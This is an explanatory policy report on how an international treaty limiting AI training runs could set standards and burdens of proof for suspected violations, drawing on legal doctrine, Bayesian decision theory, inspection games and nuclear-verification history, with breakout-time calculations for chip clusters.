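# Standards and Burden of Proof for Suspected Prohibited AI Training

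## What has to be proved, and the vocabulary of proof

An international agreement limiting the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems would need a rule for deciding when a party had broken it. Training happens on computer chips inside buildings that other states cannot freely enter, and the same chips do permitted work. The rule would have to specify how strong the evidence of a forbidden training run must be, which side has to produce it, and what happens if it remains inconclusive. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. Courts and arms control bodies have long faced the same questions, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

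Suppose an agreement exists and a state has declared a data center with ten thousand AI chips, all used for inference, which means running finished models to get outputs. Power meters at the site then record a pattern that does not look like inference. The operator says a physics group had borrowed the chips for a simulation, which may be true. The monitoring body now has an anomaly, which is an observation that does not fit the declaration and has not yet been explained to the body's satisfaction.

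Training produces a model by repeatedly running data through it, measuring the error and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference uses the model without changing its parameters. Both consist largely of the same matrix arithmetic on the same chips, which scientists also use to run simulations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers whether outside measurements such as power draw could distinguish training from inference. It judges that a well-resourced state could defeat many of these methods fairly easily, unless inspectors had first seen the code and recorded the measurements that approved work produces.

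An operator may claim that suspected training was really a physics simulation, which is a known difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could move it to other kinds of chips. The monitoring body could classify it from the code or from the way data moves between chips, or use a checking procedure designed for that kind of work. If the simulation is not sensitive, the operator could open it to inspection. The paper only outlines these options, and the last one fails when a state has a legitimate reason to keep the simulation secret.

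### What an accuser would have to show

"They broke the agreement" is several claims packed together, and the evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the next.

The first thing to be proved is that training took place. The power record in the example suggests that the chips were not doing the declared inference, but it does not rule out the simulation. Even proof that the operator lied would not establish that anyone trained a model, though the false declaration may itself be a breach.

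The training must also have exceeded the limit. Proposals usually set limits in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in a run. Scher and Thiergart use this measure as a proxy for danger and expect it to become a worse one as algorithms improve. The count depends on how many chips took part, for how long and how efficiently. In their cost estimates, Baker and colleagues assume that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full use, and they note that training commonly reaches around half the theoretical maximum. On those figures, ten thousand H100s would need about twelve days to pass a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even conclusive proof that the cluster had trained a model for three days would account for only about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the limit.

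Whether the run also has to be undeclared depends on how the parties write the rule. Under a flat ban, declaring the run makes no difference. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a US-Chinese agreement that permits large runs as long as the state declares them in advance and accepts monitoring. Under that agreement, a large run is not a breach in itself, but failing to declare it is. The relevant evidence is then a comparison of what the chips did with what the state reported. That comparison can fail if the state misuses a declared cluster or keeps an undeclared one.

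Proof must also establish who was responsible. The chips may belong to a cloud company that rents them to a customer abroad, and the host government may have known nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help identify the responsible party. A cloud provider or host government would normally notice a violation on its own premises before an international monitor did, so its report would point to the culprit, while a failure to report would suggest complicity. Silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a provider that noticed nothing would also have nothing to report. Drafters could avoid much of the problem by making each state responsible for every large cluster on its territory, whoever runs it.

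Some rules would also require proof of intent. An operator can exceed a limit accidentally by miscounting operations or letting a job run too long, and no sensor on a chip can distinguish this from a deliberate violation. Evidence of intent would have to come from orders, messages and people, but a message ordering a secret run may not show how large the run became.

Splitting up the accusation also shows that each claim can be more likely than not while the accusation as a whole is not. If the evidence makes each of the first four claims 80 percent likely, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. In practice the claims tend to be true or false together, which makes the combined probability higher, but an agreement should still state whether its standard of proof applies to each claim or to the whole accusation.

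### Who must prove it, and how strongly

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, describes a general principle in national and international law that the party making an assertion has to prove it. She also records exceptions, such as when the other side can obtain the evidence far more easily. This exception fits a data center well, because the operator has the logs, code and staff, while the accuser has only a power reading.

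A milder option than reversing the whole burden of proof is to shift only the burden of production, the narrower duty to offer evidence or an explanation. In the example, the monitoring body would present the anomaly, and the operator would then have to support its physics explanation with evidence such as job records or the simulation's output. If the operator did so and the result was still unclear, the accuser would lose, because it would still bear the burden of proof.

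Technical writers on verification start with proof of compliance rather than proof of violation. Baker and colleagues call the inspecting party the "Verifier" and the inspected party the "Prover", which must demonstrate its compliance. They mention 90 percent confidence as a level that a Verifier might accept. This means confidence that the state complied, which is a different test from confidence that it cheated. A monitor who thinks compliance is 60 percent likely can neither certify the state as compliant nor find that it cheated. Much of the difficulty with anomalies arises in such cases, and two negotiators who both ask for "90 percent" may want opposite rules for them.

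The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone may make the finding. Lawyers usually arrange standards as a ladder.

| Standard | What it requires | Where it is at home |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | A factual basis on which a careful person could believe the allegation; no agreed percentage | Opening investigations; many international fact-finding inquiries |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50 percent | Most civil cases in common-law countries |
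| Clear and convincing | Clearly more than that, short of near-certainty | More serious civil cases, mainly in the United States |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Near-certainty, which commentators often put at 90 to 95 percent | Criminal cases |

The percentages make the ladder look more precise than courts usually claim it is. Many continental European systems ask whether the evidence has convinced the judge, without using a number, and Bills cites research suggesting that the two approaches do not lead to very different outcomes. She also separates the strength of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it, an idea that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. A standard that consists only of a percentage does not account for weight. Readings from one power meter might support a 70 percent probability of training, and so might a file of logs, interviews and network records,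 but the second estimate is safer to act on because less remains to be discovered that could overturn it.

International law has no agreed standard of proof. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, chooses its standard case by case and often leaves it unstated. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States defended its attacks on Iranian oil installations as a response to attacks on ships. The court put the burden of proof on the United States and found its evidence about one Iranian mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins voted for the outcome, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) she objected that nobody could tell what standard the evidence had failed to meet. In the court's earlier cases, she found little to guide litigants beyond a general agreement that graver charges require more confidence.

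Bills reviewed the court's practice two decades later and still found it inconsistent, though with a pattern. The court has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and "conclusive" evidence in disputes over the use of force, but has accepted "sufficient" evidence in matters such as boundaries. She attributes much of the variation to the court's sensitivity to the interests of the states before it. A prohibited training run has no settled place on that scale. One government could describe it as a threat to international security and another as a late filing. If the treaty did not name a standard, the description chosen would largely determine which standard applied.

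### How things stand in December 2026

Governments are some distance from having to make that choice. Two agreements on AI between the United States and China do not restrict how much anyone may train. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side explained how this would work.

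Researchers have gone further than governments, drafting treaty texts and studying monitoring in detail. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches, from security features inside chips to interviews and whistleblower programs, that they think could together eventually give states real confidence. They add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though physical access to data centers could make up for some of what was missing.

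### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty in a case like the physics simulation, but Daley argues that they cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he holds that technical evidence narrows the range of plausible answers, because instruments have detection limits, evasion takes resources and false alarms occur at measurable rates. Within that range, governments decide politically how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and so what counts as "adequate" verification.

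Daley's main example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three, but Daley points out that neither figure came from a seismologist.

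The history mostly supports him, although an earlier American figure did have a technical basis. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that US officials started from 20 inspections a year, based on the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. American diplomats even objected on principle to haggling, and *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, a US background paper from the Geneva talks, rejects any quota resting on "a purely political decision". Yet the Kennedy administration came to regard eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating and asked for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the Soviets accepted suitable arrangements for carrying them out. Seismology could explain why zero inspections was a problem and why hundreds were unnecessary,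 but it could not justify choosing seven over five.

A compromise at five inspections might not have saved a ban that included underground tests, because the number was not the only obstacle. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and Burr and Montford quote his later admission that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The two sides also misunderstood each other. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes informal talks, held without an interpreter, after which the Soviets believed that the Americans would accept two to four inspections, while the American negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the one category that needed inspectors.

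The negotiators in 1963 were arguing about how well a system should work before anyone was accused, which is a separate question from the standard of proof in a particular case. The two choices are very similar, since both set how much doubt the parties will accept. For a limit on training, Daley lists questions of the first kind: how large an undeclared run the system must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to add up a run spread over several sites. Setting a standard of proof also raises the question of how much harm would follow from wrongly finding a violation and from wrongly finding none.

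Daley also warns that opponents can exploit honest doubt. During the test ban debate, engineers knew that a large enough underground cavity would muffle an explosion. How much this helped a cheater depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Both critics and supporters of the ban could cite real science. Critics made the assumptions most favorable to cheating and called the treaty unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way.

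Daley expects a loop with AI. A government that demands more certainty has to ask for more access, which exposes more secrets, so the inspected state restricts what it shows and leaves more doubt. For example, inspectors would probably need to look at the physics group's code to be nearly certain that it was not training a model, and if the group works for the defense ministry, the state will refuse. Daley does not think that any procedure can remove this conflict. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, and that scientists from both sides jointly test what monitoring can detect and what it reveals before negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley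 concedes that an AI version would have to be much faster.

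## How much proof to require: error costs, base rates and incentives

The monitoring body with the unexplained power record must choose a response before it knows whether anyone trained a model, and it can err in two directions. It can act against a state that complied, or it can leave a real violation alone. Call the cost of acting wrongly C_F and the cost of wrongly not acting C_M, and let p be the probability of a violation in light of all the evidence. Acting is a mistake only if the state complied, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back is a mistake only if the state cheated, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

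p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Legal theorists apply the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 percent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

A treaty body can do more than convict or acquit, and for each response it must weigh the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of wrongly failing to act. Querying the operator does little harm if the chips turn out to have been running a simulation. If failing to ask about a real violation is 99 times as harmful as asking needlessly, the body should ask once the probability of a violation reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Destroying the chips is irreversible, and if doing so wrongly is nine times as harmful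 as wrongly leaving them intact, the threshold rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. A treaty with one standard for every response would set it too high for queries, too low for destruction, or both.

C_M covers only the harm that the response would have averted. If the operator has already copied the finished model abroad, destroying the chips averts little harm, so the threshold for destroying them is high however dangerous the model is. If the body can still act next week, C_M for not acting today covers only the harm from a week's delay.

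Only the ratio between the cost of a wrong finding and the cost of a missed violation matters. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying both by the same factor does not change the balance. He uses this to challenge the usual argument that criminal cases need strict proof because the stakes are high, since high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse. The same objection applies to the International Court of Justice's habit of asking for more certainty about graver charges. A graver charge justifies a higher threshold only if the harm from a wrong finding grows faster than the harm from a missed violation, and with a forbidden training run, both could grow in proportion.

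### What one alarm is worth

The threshold applies to the probability after the evidence has come in, and Bayes' rule gives that probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 monitored cases is a violation, and that a detector raises an alarm in 99 percent of violations and 1 percent of permitted cases. Among 100,000 cases, the 100 violations produce 99 alarms and the 99,900 permitted cases produce 999, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, come from violations. In terms of odds, an alarm is 99 times as likely in a violation as in a permitted case (a likelihood ratio of 99), so it raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to 99:999. These rates are illustrative, and the true ones depend on the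 sensor and the workload.

Concluding that the state is 99 percent likely to have cheated because the detector is "99 percent accurate" ignores the starting odds, an error called the base rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, which here would mean dismissing the alarm because most alarms are false. The alarm raised the probability of a violation about ninetyfold, to well above the 1 percent needed for a query.

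Combining Bayes' rule with the cost formula shows how strong the evidence must be for each response. The likelihood ratio must exceed the starting odds of compliance multiplied by C_F/C_M, as Kaplow (2013) derives in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*. The suspension of chip sales below is an added example in which the two errors are equally costly.

| Response | C_F : C_M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed if 1 case in 1,000 is a violation | Likelihood ratio needed if 1 case in 20 is a violation |
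|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the operator | 1 : 99 | 1% | about 10 | about 0.2 |
| Suspension of chip sales | 1 : 1 | 50% | 999 | 19 |
| Destruction of the chips | 9 : 1 | 90% | about 9,000 | 171 |

A single alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 justifies only the query when violations are rare. When violations are common, it also justifies the suspension, but not destruction. How much a second piece of evidence would add depends on whether it is independent of the first.

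The value of 0.2 means that the body should send a query even when the evidence somewhat favors the state. In a similar medical example from Kaplow, a patient has a one in five chance of an illness and the test result is uninformative. The doctor should still give the treatment if it does a hundred times as much good for the sick as harm to the healthy. Kaplow adds that a regulator may be right to deny a nuclear power plant a license because of a small probability of disaster. The same logic supports routine checks under a training limit, even when no anomaly has been found.

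### A base rate without a history

Nobody has yet monitored an international training limit, so there is no observed rate of violations. It is also unsettled what unit the rate should be measured in. If the violation rate is 1 in 1,000 per data center per month, a state with 50 data centers would cause about six false alarms a year and, if violations were independent of each other, would have a 45 percent chance of committing at least one violation. If the rate is instead 1 in 1,000 per state per year, states would violate the limit far less often.

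The record of other agreements could supply a starting figure, but that figure depends on which agreements and states are included. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with made-up lung cancer rates of 3 percent among smokers and 0.1 percent among people who exercise regularly. These rates leave the risk for a smoker who exercises unclear. Likewise, a state may belong to one group that has mostly kept its arms control promises and to another that has often broken them.

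Once the treaty was running, the body could better estimate the base rate of violations by fully auditing a random sample of sites, whatever the sensors had shown. If 300 audits found nothing, and an audit never missed a violation, the body could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 audits with no violations found. Until it had such results, the body could check whether its decision stayed the same across a range of base rates.

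A high base rate alone should not justify a finding, even if it puts the probability above the threshold. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99 percent likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict him on that basis. Philosophers disagree about why, but one explanation is that prosecutors could present the same statistic against the innocent prisoner, so it has a likelihood ratio of one. A treaty body could reasonably send more inspectors to the kinds of states that often cheat. But to find that one of them had cheated, it should require evidence that would probably have looked different if the state had complied.

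### What the standard does to behavior

The arithmetic so far treats the base rate as fixed, but states will know the standard of proof and adjust to it. Inspection games model this adjustment. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* (Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and colleagues, 1996) treats the inspector and the inspected state as players with conflicting interests. The inspector has imperfect evidence and has to weigh false alarms against missed violations.

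In a stripped-down version, a state gains G from a violation and suffers a penalty L whenever a signal counts as proof. Such signals follow a fraction d of violations and a fraction f of permitted activity. Complying costs f × L on average, and cheating brings G − d × L, so the state complies only if

(d − f) × L > G.

If ambiguous signals never have consequences, d (the chance that a cheating state is penalized) and f (the chance that a compliant state is) are both zero, so the penalty doesn't deter cheating. It also fails to deter if ambiguous signals always have consequences and nearly every site eventually produces one, because d and f then both approach one, and compliant states are penalized too. The penalty needed depends on the difference between d and f. If d is 99 percent and f is 1 percent, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough. If a weak sensor makes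 d 60 percent and f 30 percent, the penalty must be more than three times the gain.

Kaplow illustrates the second failure with a parking meter example in which police ticket cars at random and a court upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter doesn't lower a driver's chance of being punished, so nobody pays and every conviction is correct. Conversely, if a system deters almost everyone, most of the few people it punishes may be innocent. Nearly all alarms will be false in a treaty that works, so a low share of correct findings doesn't prove that a treaty is failing.

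Inspection games also suggest how a base rate of violations might arise. If every state complied, inspections would not be worth their cost, but if they stopped, states would gain by cheating. In the simplest version, the stable outcome is that states cheat just often enough to make an inspection worth its cost. If an inspection costs a hundredth of what catching a violation is worth, that rate is 1 percent. Surprisingly, the rate depends on the inspector's costs and not on how tempted the state is. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed payoffs.

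Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models noisy monitoring in a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that demand was weak or that a member secretly overproduced. Whenever the price falls below a trigger, all the firms abandon their limits for a fixed period and then return to them. This makes cheating unprofitable, so in equilibrium nobody cheats. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. Each firm can work out that nobody was to blame, but they all carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

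A training treaty could borrow this idea by attaching a fixed, limited consequence, such as six months of extra inspections, to any anomaly that stays unexplained, without a finding of guilt. The consequence would have to be large enough to deter violations but small enough that compliant states would rather accept it occasionally than leave the treaty. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, a treaty body can also investigate before the consequence takes effect.

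The rule for penalties then differs from the rule for stopping a run that is under way. To stop a run, the body needs to know how likely it is that the run is forbidden. A penalty for a past run works mainly through its effect on later decisions, both by deterring violations and by discouraging permitted work, which economists call chilling. The physics group might give up its simulation for fear of setting off an alarm. For penalties, Kaplow derives the condition

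likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain).

Here Chilled and Deterred are the numbers of permitted and forbidden acts, respectively, that a slightly lower threshold would discourage. Loss is the social loss from discouraging one permitted act, and Gain is the social gain from discouraging one forbidden act. The base rate does not appear. If nothing is chilled and wrongful penalties do harm only by weakening deterrence, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of one, which is also where the difference between d and f is largest. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) similarly finds that a more-likely-than-not standard, combined with common-law rules for excluding evidence, can give people efficient incentives to take care. Kaplow argues that such rules, which leave out the base rate, are optimal only in the special case without chilling.

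A treaty is unlikely to be such a case. With the detector in the example, a threshold of one would penalize about ten compliant operators for every violator, and a state that expects wrongful penalties can refuse to join.

### Who should produce the evidence

Before imposing any penalty, the body has to decide whether to keep investigating. In Kaplow's analysis, stronger initial evidence does not always make a case more worth pursuing once the cost of further inquiry is included. A weak lead may be worth following if one witness could settle it, while a stronger one may not be if it requires an exhaustive search. The physics group's job records might explain the power reading in an afternoon, but the cost of getting them depends heavily on who has to do it.

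*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) analyzes the burden of production as a way to save the cost of presenting evidence. A party with this burden loses if it stays silent, so it presents the evidence whenever the evidence helps its case. The other party can stay silent either way. The expected cost of putting the burden on the accuser is therefore the probability of a violation times the accuser's cost of proving it, while the expected cost of putting it on the accused is the probability of compliance times the accused's cost of proving compliance. The burden should go on the party with the lower expected cost.

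Who bears the burden of proof is a separate choice from the standard of proof. Hay and Spier imagine that both parties can present perfectly reliable evidence, such as an undisputed videotape, and that both expect the court to rule for the accuser if neither presents any. If the accused does not produce the tape, the court can conclude that the tape is damning, whether the standard is 1 percent or 99 percent.

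Their model also helps explain why accusers usually bear the burden. If 90 percent of people obey the law and the accuser's costs are 50 percent higher than the accused's, the burden should stay with the accuser unless the initial evidence is more than six times as likely to appear when there is a violation as when there is none. The burden shifts once the accuser has made an initial case. In American employment law, for example, a woman who shows that her employer dismissed her but kept men in a similar position can require the employer to offer evidence of a lawful reason.

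In the data center example, where 1 case in 1,000 is a violation, the burden should start with the accuser unless the accuser's costs are 999 times the operator's. After one alarm, a tenfold difference is enough to shift the burden to the operator. A difference of that size is plausible because the operator already holds the logs, so the arithmetic supports shifting the burden of production once the monitoring body has presented the anomaly.

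Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence contains and can present it at a low cost relative to the stakes. They find that if the legal standard of care is also efficient, the allocation of the burden does not affect whether people obey the law. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, instead starts from the effect on conduct and recommends that when a dispute concerns one party's behavior, the other party should bear the burden, because this gives the strongest incentives. Here, that would be the accuser. A treaty could follow this advice only where the accuser can get the evidence, which is doubtful when it is inside a foreign data center.

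If the simulation is a military secret, exposing it may be the main harm to the operator. Counting that harm can eliminate the tenfold advantage, in which case the burden of proof should return to the accuser.

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that such losses have prevented many arms agreements. In their model, one state can arm secretly and another monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access to detect cheating at a rate that makes it unprofitable, but not so much that it would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, although both states would gain from one.

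Their cases show how much the limit depends on what else inspectors would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programs. The office that had hidden those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

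A narrower method of inspection can sometimes solve the problem. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed a sensor at one missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

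Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, some level of it would always make a deal possible. That is too optimistic for AI training, because their model includes missed violations but not false alarms. If a sensor mistook simulations for training, the parties would still have to choose between ignoring some signals and penalizing innocent states.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley borrows its contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centers between the two, because they are large and visible but may serve companies, spies and armed forces at once. He proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from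 everything else and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected. He considers it unproven whether this would work against a determined state.

### When rivals disagree about costs and probabilities

The cost formula requires numbers that rival governments will dispute. An accuser who thinks a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful response should act once the probability of a violation reaches 10 percent. If the accused state holds the opposite view, its threshold is 90 percent. At a probability of 50 percent, they reach opposite conclusions even though both apply the formula correctly, and each has a reason to exaggerate the harm of the error it fears more. They would probably find it easier to agree on thresholds before either knew which would be accused, but a state far ahead in AI might already expect to be the accused.

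The formula is even less reliable when a missed violation could be catastrophic. If a missed violation is a million times as harmful as a wrongful response, the probability threshold for acting is about one in a million. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 is already far above that, so following the formula would mean acting against every state at all times, even with no evidence. That would be reasonable for an easy routine check, but not for a military strike. A strike could itself cause a catastrophe, so C_F has an extreme tail too, and it might fail to stop the training, which lowers C_M. People also can't reliably distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. It is safer to compare all the available responses, including further inquiry, than to compare only a strike with doing nothing.

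Rivals may also agree about the evidence and still disagree about how likely a violation is. Suppose both accept a likelihood ratio of 99 for an alarm. A government that initially put the probability of a violation at 1 in 20 now puts it at 84 percent. One that started at 1 in 10,000 now puts it at 1 percent. The accused government may know the truth, but its word will not persuade a rival that expects it to lie.

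The parties could avoid arguing about each other's honesty by writing the standard as a likelihood ratio, since joint sensor tests can measure how often prohibited training and permitted work each trigger an alarm. They would then agree on how much evidence is enough, but their confidence that a violation occurred would still depend on their initial estimates. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would bring a government that initially put the probability of a violation at 1 in 1,000 to about 50 percent, and one that put it at 1 in 20 to about 98 percent.

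## How quickly a violation can be completed

A monitoring body can usually gather stronger evidence by waiting, but that evidence can help prevent a violation only if it arrives before the violation is complete. Once an operator has trained a forbidden model and copied it to other sites, even conclusive proof comes too late. Daley notes that detection at that stage gives governments information but no warning. The amount of proof a treaty can require before anyone intervenes therefore depends on the breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to the point where it produces what the parties wanted to prevent.

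### Detection in time to respond

In January 1961, while governments were debating how to catch violations of a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that a state will cheat even if it expects to be detected, as long as it also expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

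Iklé distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. Restoration only returns the injured state to where it would have been without a treaty, so a cheater loses little if it is caught and gains if it is not. Under a training limit, restoration would presumably mean that the injured state trains a large model of its own. If the parties signed because they thought such models dangerous, that response would add to the danger. Punishment deters better, and the injured state can wait for stronger evidence before imposing it, but not indefinitely. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people soon forget, and he expected injured governments to put other policies ahead of responding to a completed violation, so a finding that takes three years may come too late for anyone to act on it.

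Arms control writers usually credit the best-known test of timeliness to Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1980s. In Fetter's (1998) version, an agreement is verifiable if its members can detect militarily significant cheating early enough to respond and keep the cheater from benefiting. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes nearly the same test as past US practice, except that the response has to offset the threat rather than deny the benefit. The difference matters for AI because a government can offset extra missiles by building its own afterward, but denying a state the benefit of a trained model means stopping the run, securing the finished model before anyone copies it, or controlling the chips needed to use it.

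### The nuclear timetable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified what "in time" means. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its 2001 glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal weapon parts. The timeliness goal is the longest the agency wants a diversion to go undetected.

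| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

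The timeliness goals set how often inspectors visit. Inspectors need to confirm about once a month that nobody has removed a significant quantity of separated plutonium from a store all at once. For spent fuel, they need to check every three months, and for low-enriched uranium, once a year. If the visits were further apart, a state could take the material the day after one inspection and have longer to work on it before the next. To detect a slow diversion of small amounts, inspectors instead add up the material over a whole accounting period.

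The agency chose cautious assumptions for the conversion times. It assumed that the state had already built every facility it needed, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It also left out the time needed to move the material and put the finished device together.

Even so, Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) finds the agency's one-month detection goal hard to defend. A month is several times the 7 to 10 days that a state with the material already in metal form would need to convert it into weapon parts. Cochran considers that estimate realistic because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a weapon, and he doubts that inspectors could report to the agency's board, and the board to the UN Security Council,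 within the conversion time. Limited resources and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

The IAEA has since moved toward planning for each state individually. Its 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantities and conversion times but describes plans based on each state's possible routes to weapon material. This gives inspectors more time when a state would first have to build a missing plant, but it helps little when the state already has the plant. Cochran cites Marvin Miller's analysis, in which a declared centrifuge plant, once reconfigured for weapon-grade uranium, needs only hours to return to full production. A data center is more like that plant than like a store of spent fuel, because the operator can switch from permitted to forbidden work without moving anything.

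### The same arithmetic for training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They say they set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. For comparison, they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

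The prohibited amount can play the role of a significant quantity, and the time needed to compute it then corresponds to the conversion time:

breakout time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

The draft's cost estimates assume 50 percent utilization and FP8, an eight-bit number format. On those assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 32 chip-years. The run times below are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the draft.

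| H100s training together | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years | About 200 years |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 2,300 | 5 days | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days |

The times double if the operator trains in a 16-bit format, and newer chips shorten them. The estimate for 100,000 chips is probably too short, since it is hard to keep that many chips busy on such a small job.

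Suppose a treaty gives operators five days to explain an anomaly. An operator with about 2,300 H100s could start a prohibited training run on the day it receives the question and finish by the deadline. An operator with 10,000 could finish four such runs in that time.

For prevention to work, the whole sequence has to fit into the breakout time:

interval between checks + time to assess the evidence + time to intervene < breakout time.

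The full interval between checks counts as lost time because a violator would start just after a check. With 16 chips, a yearly inspection would still leave almost a year for argument before the run finished. With 1,000 chips, a weekly check followed by five days for an explanation would take slightly too long. With 10,000, no schedule of visits is practical, and the body would need instruments that report continuously. Daley likewise calls for hardware that reports during a run and a rapid procedure for challenges. He thinks large runs are reasonable to monitor because they need chips, power and coordination that can leave evidence before the model is complete.

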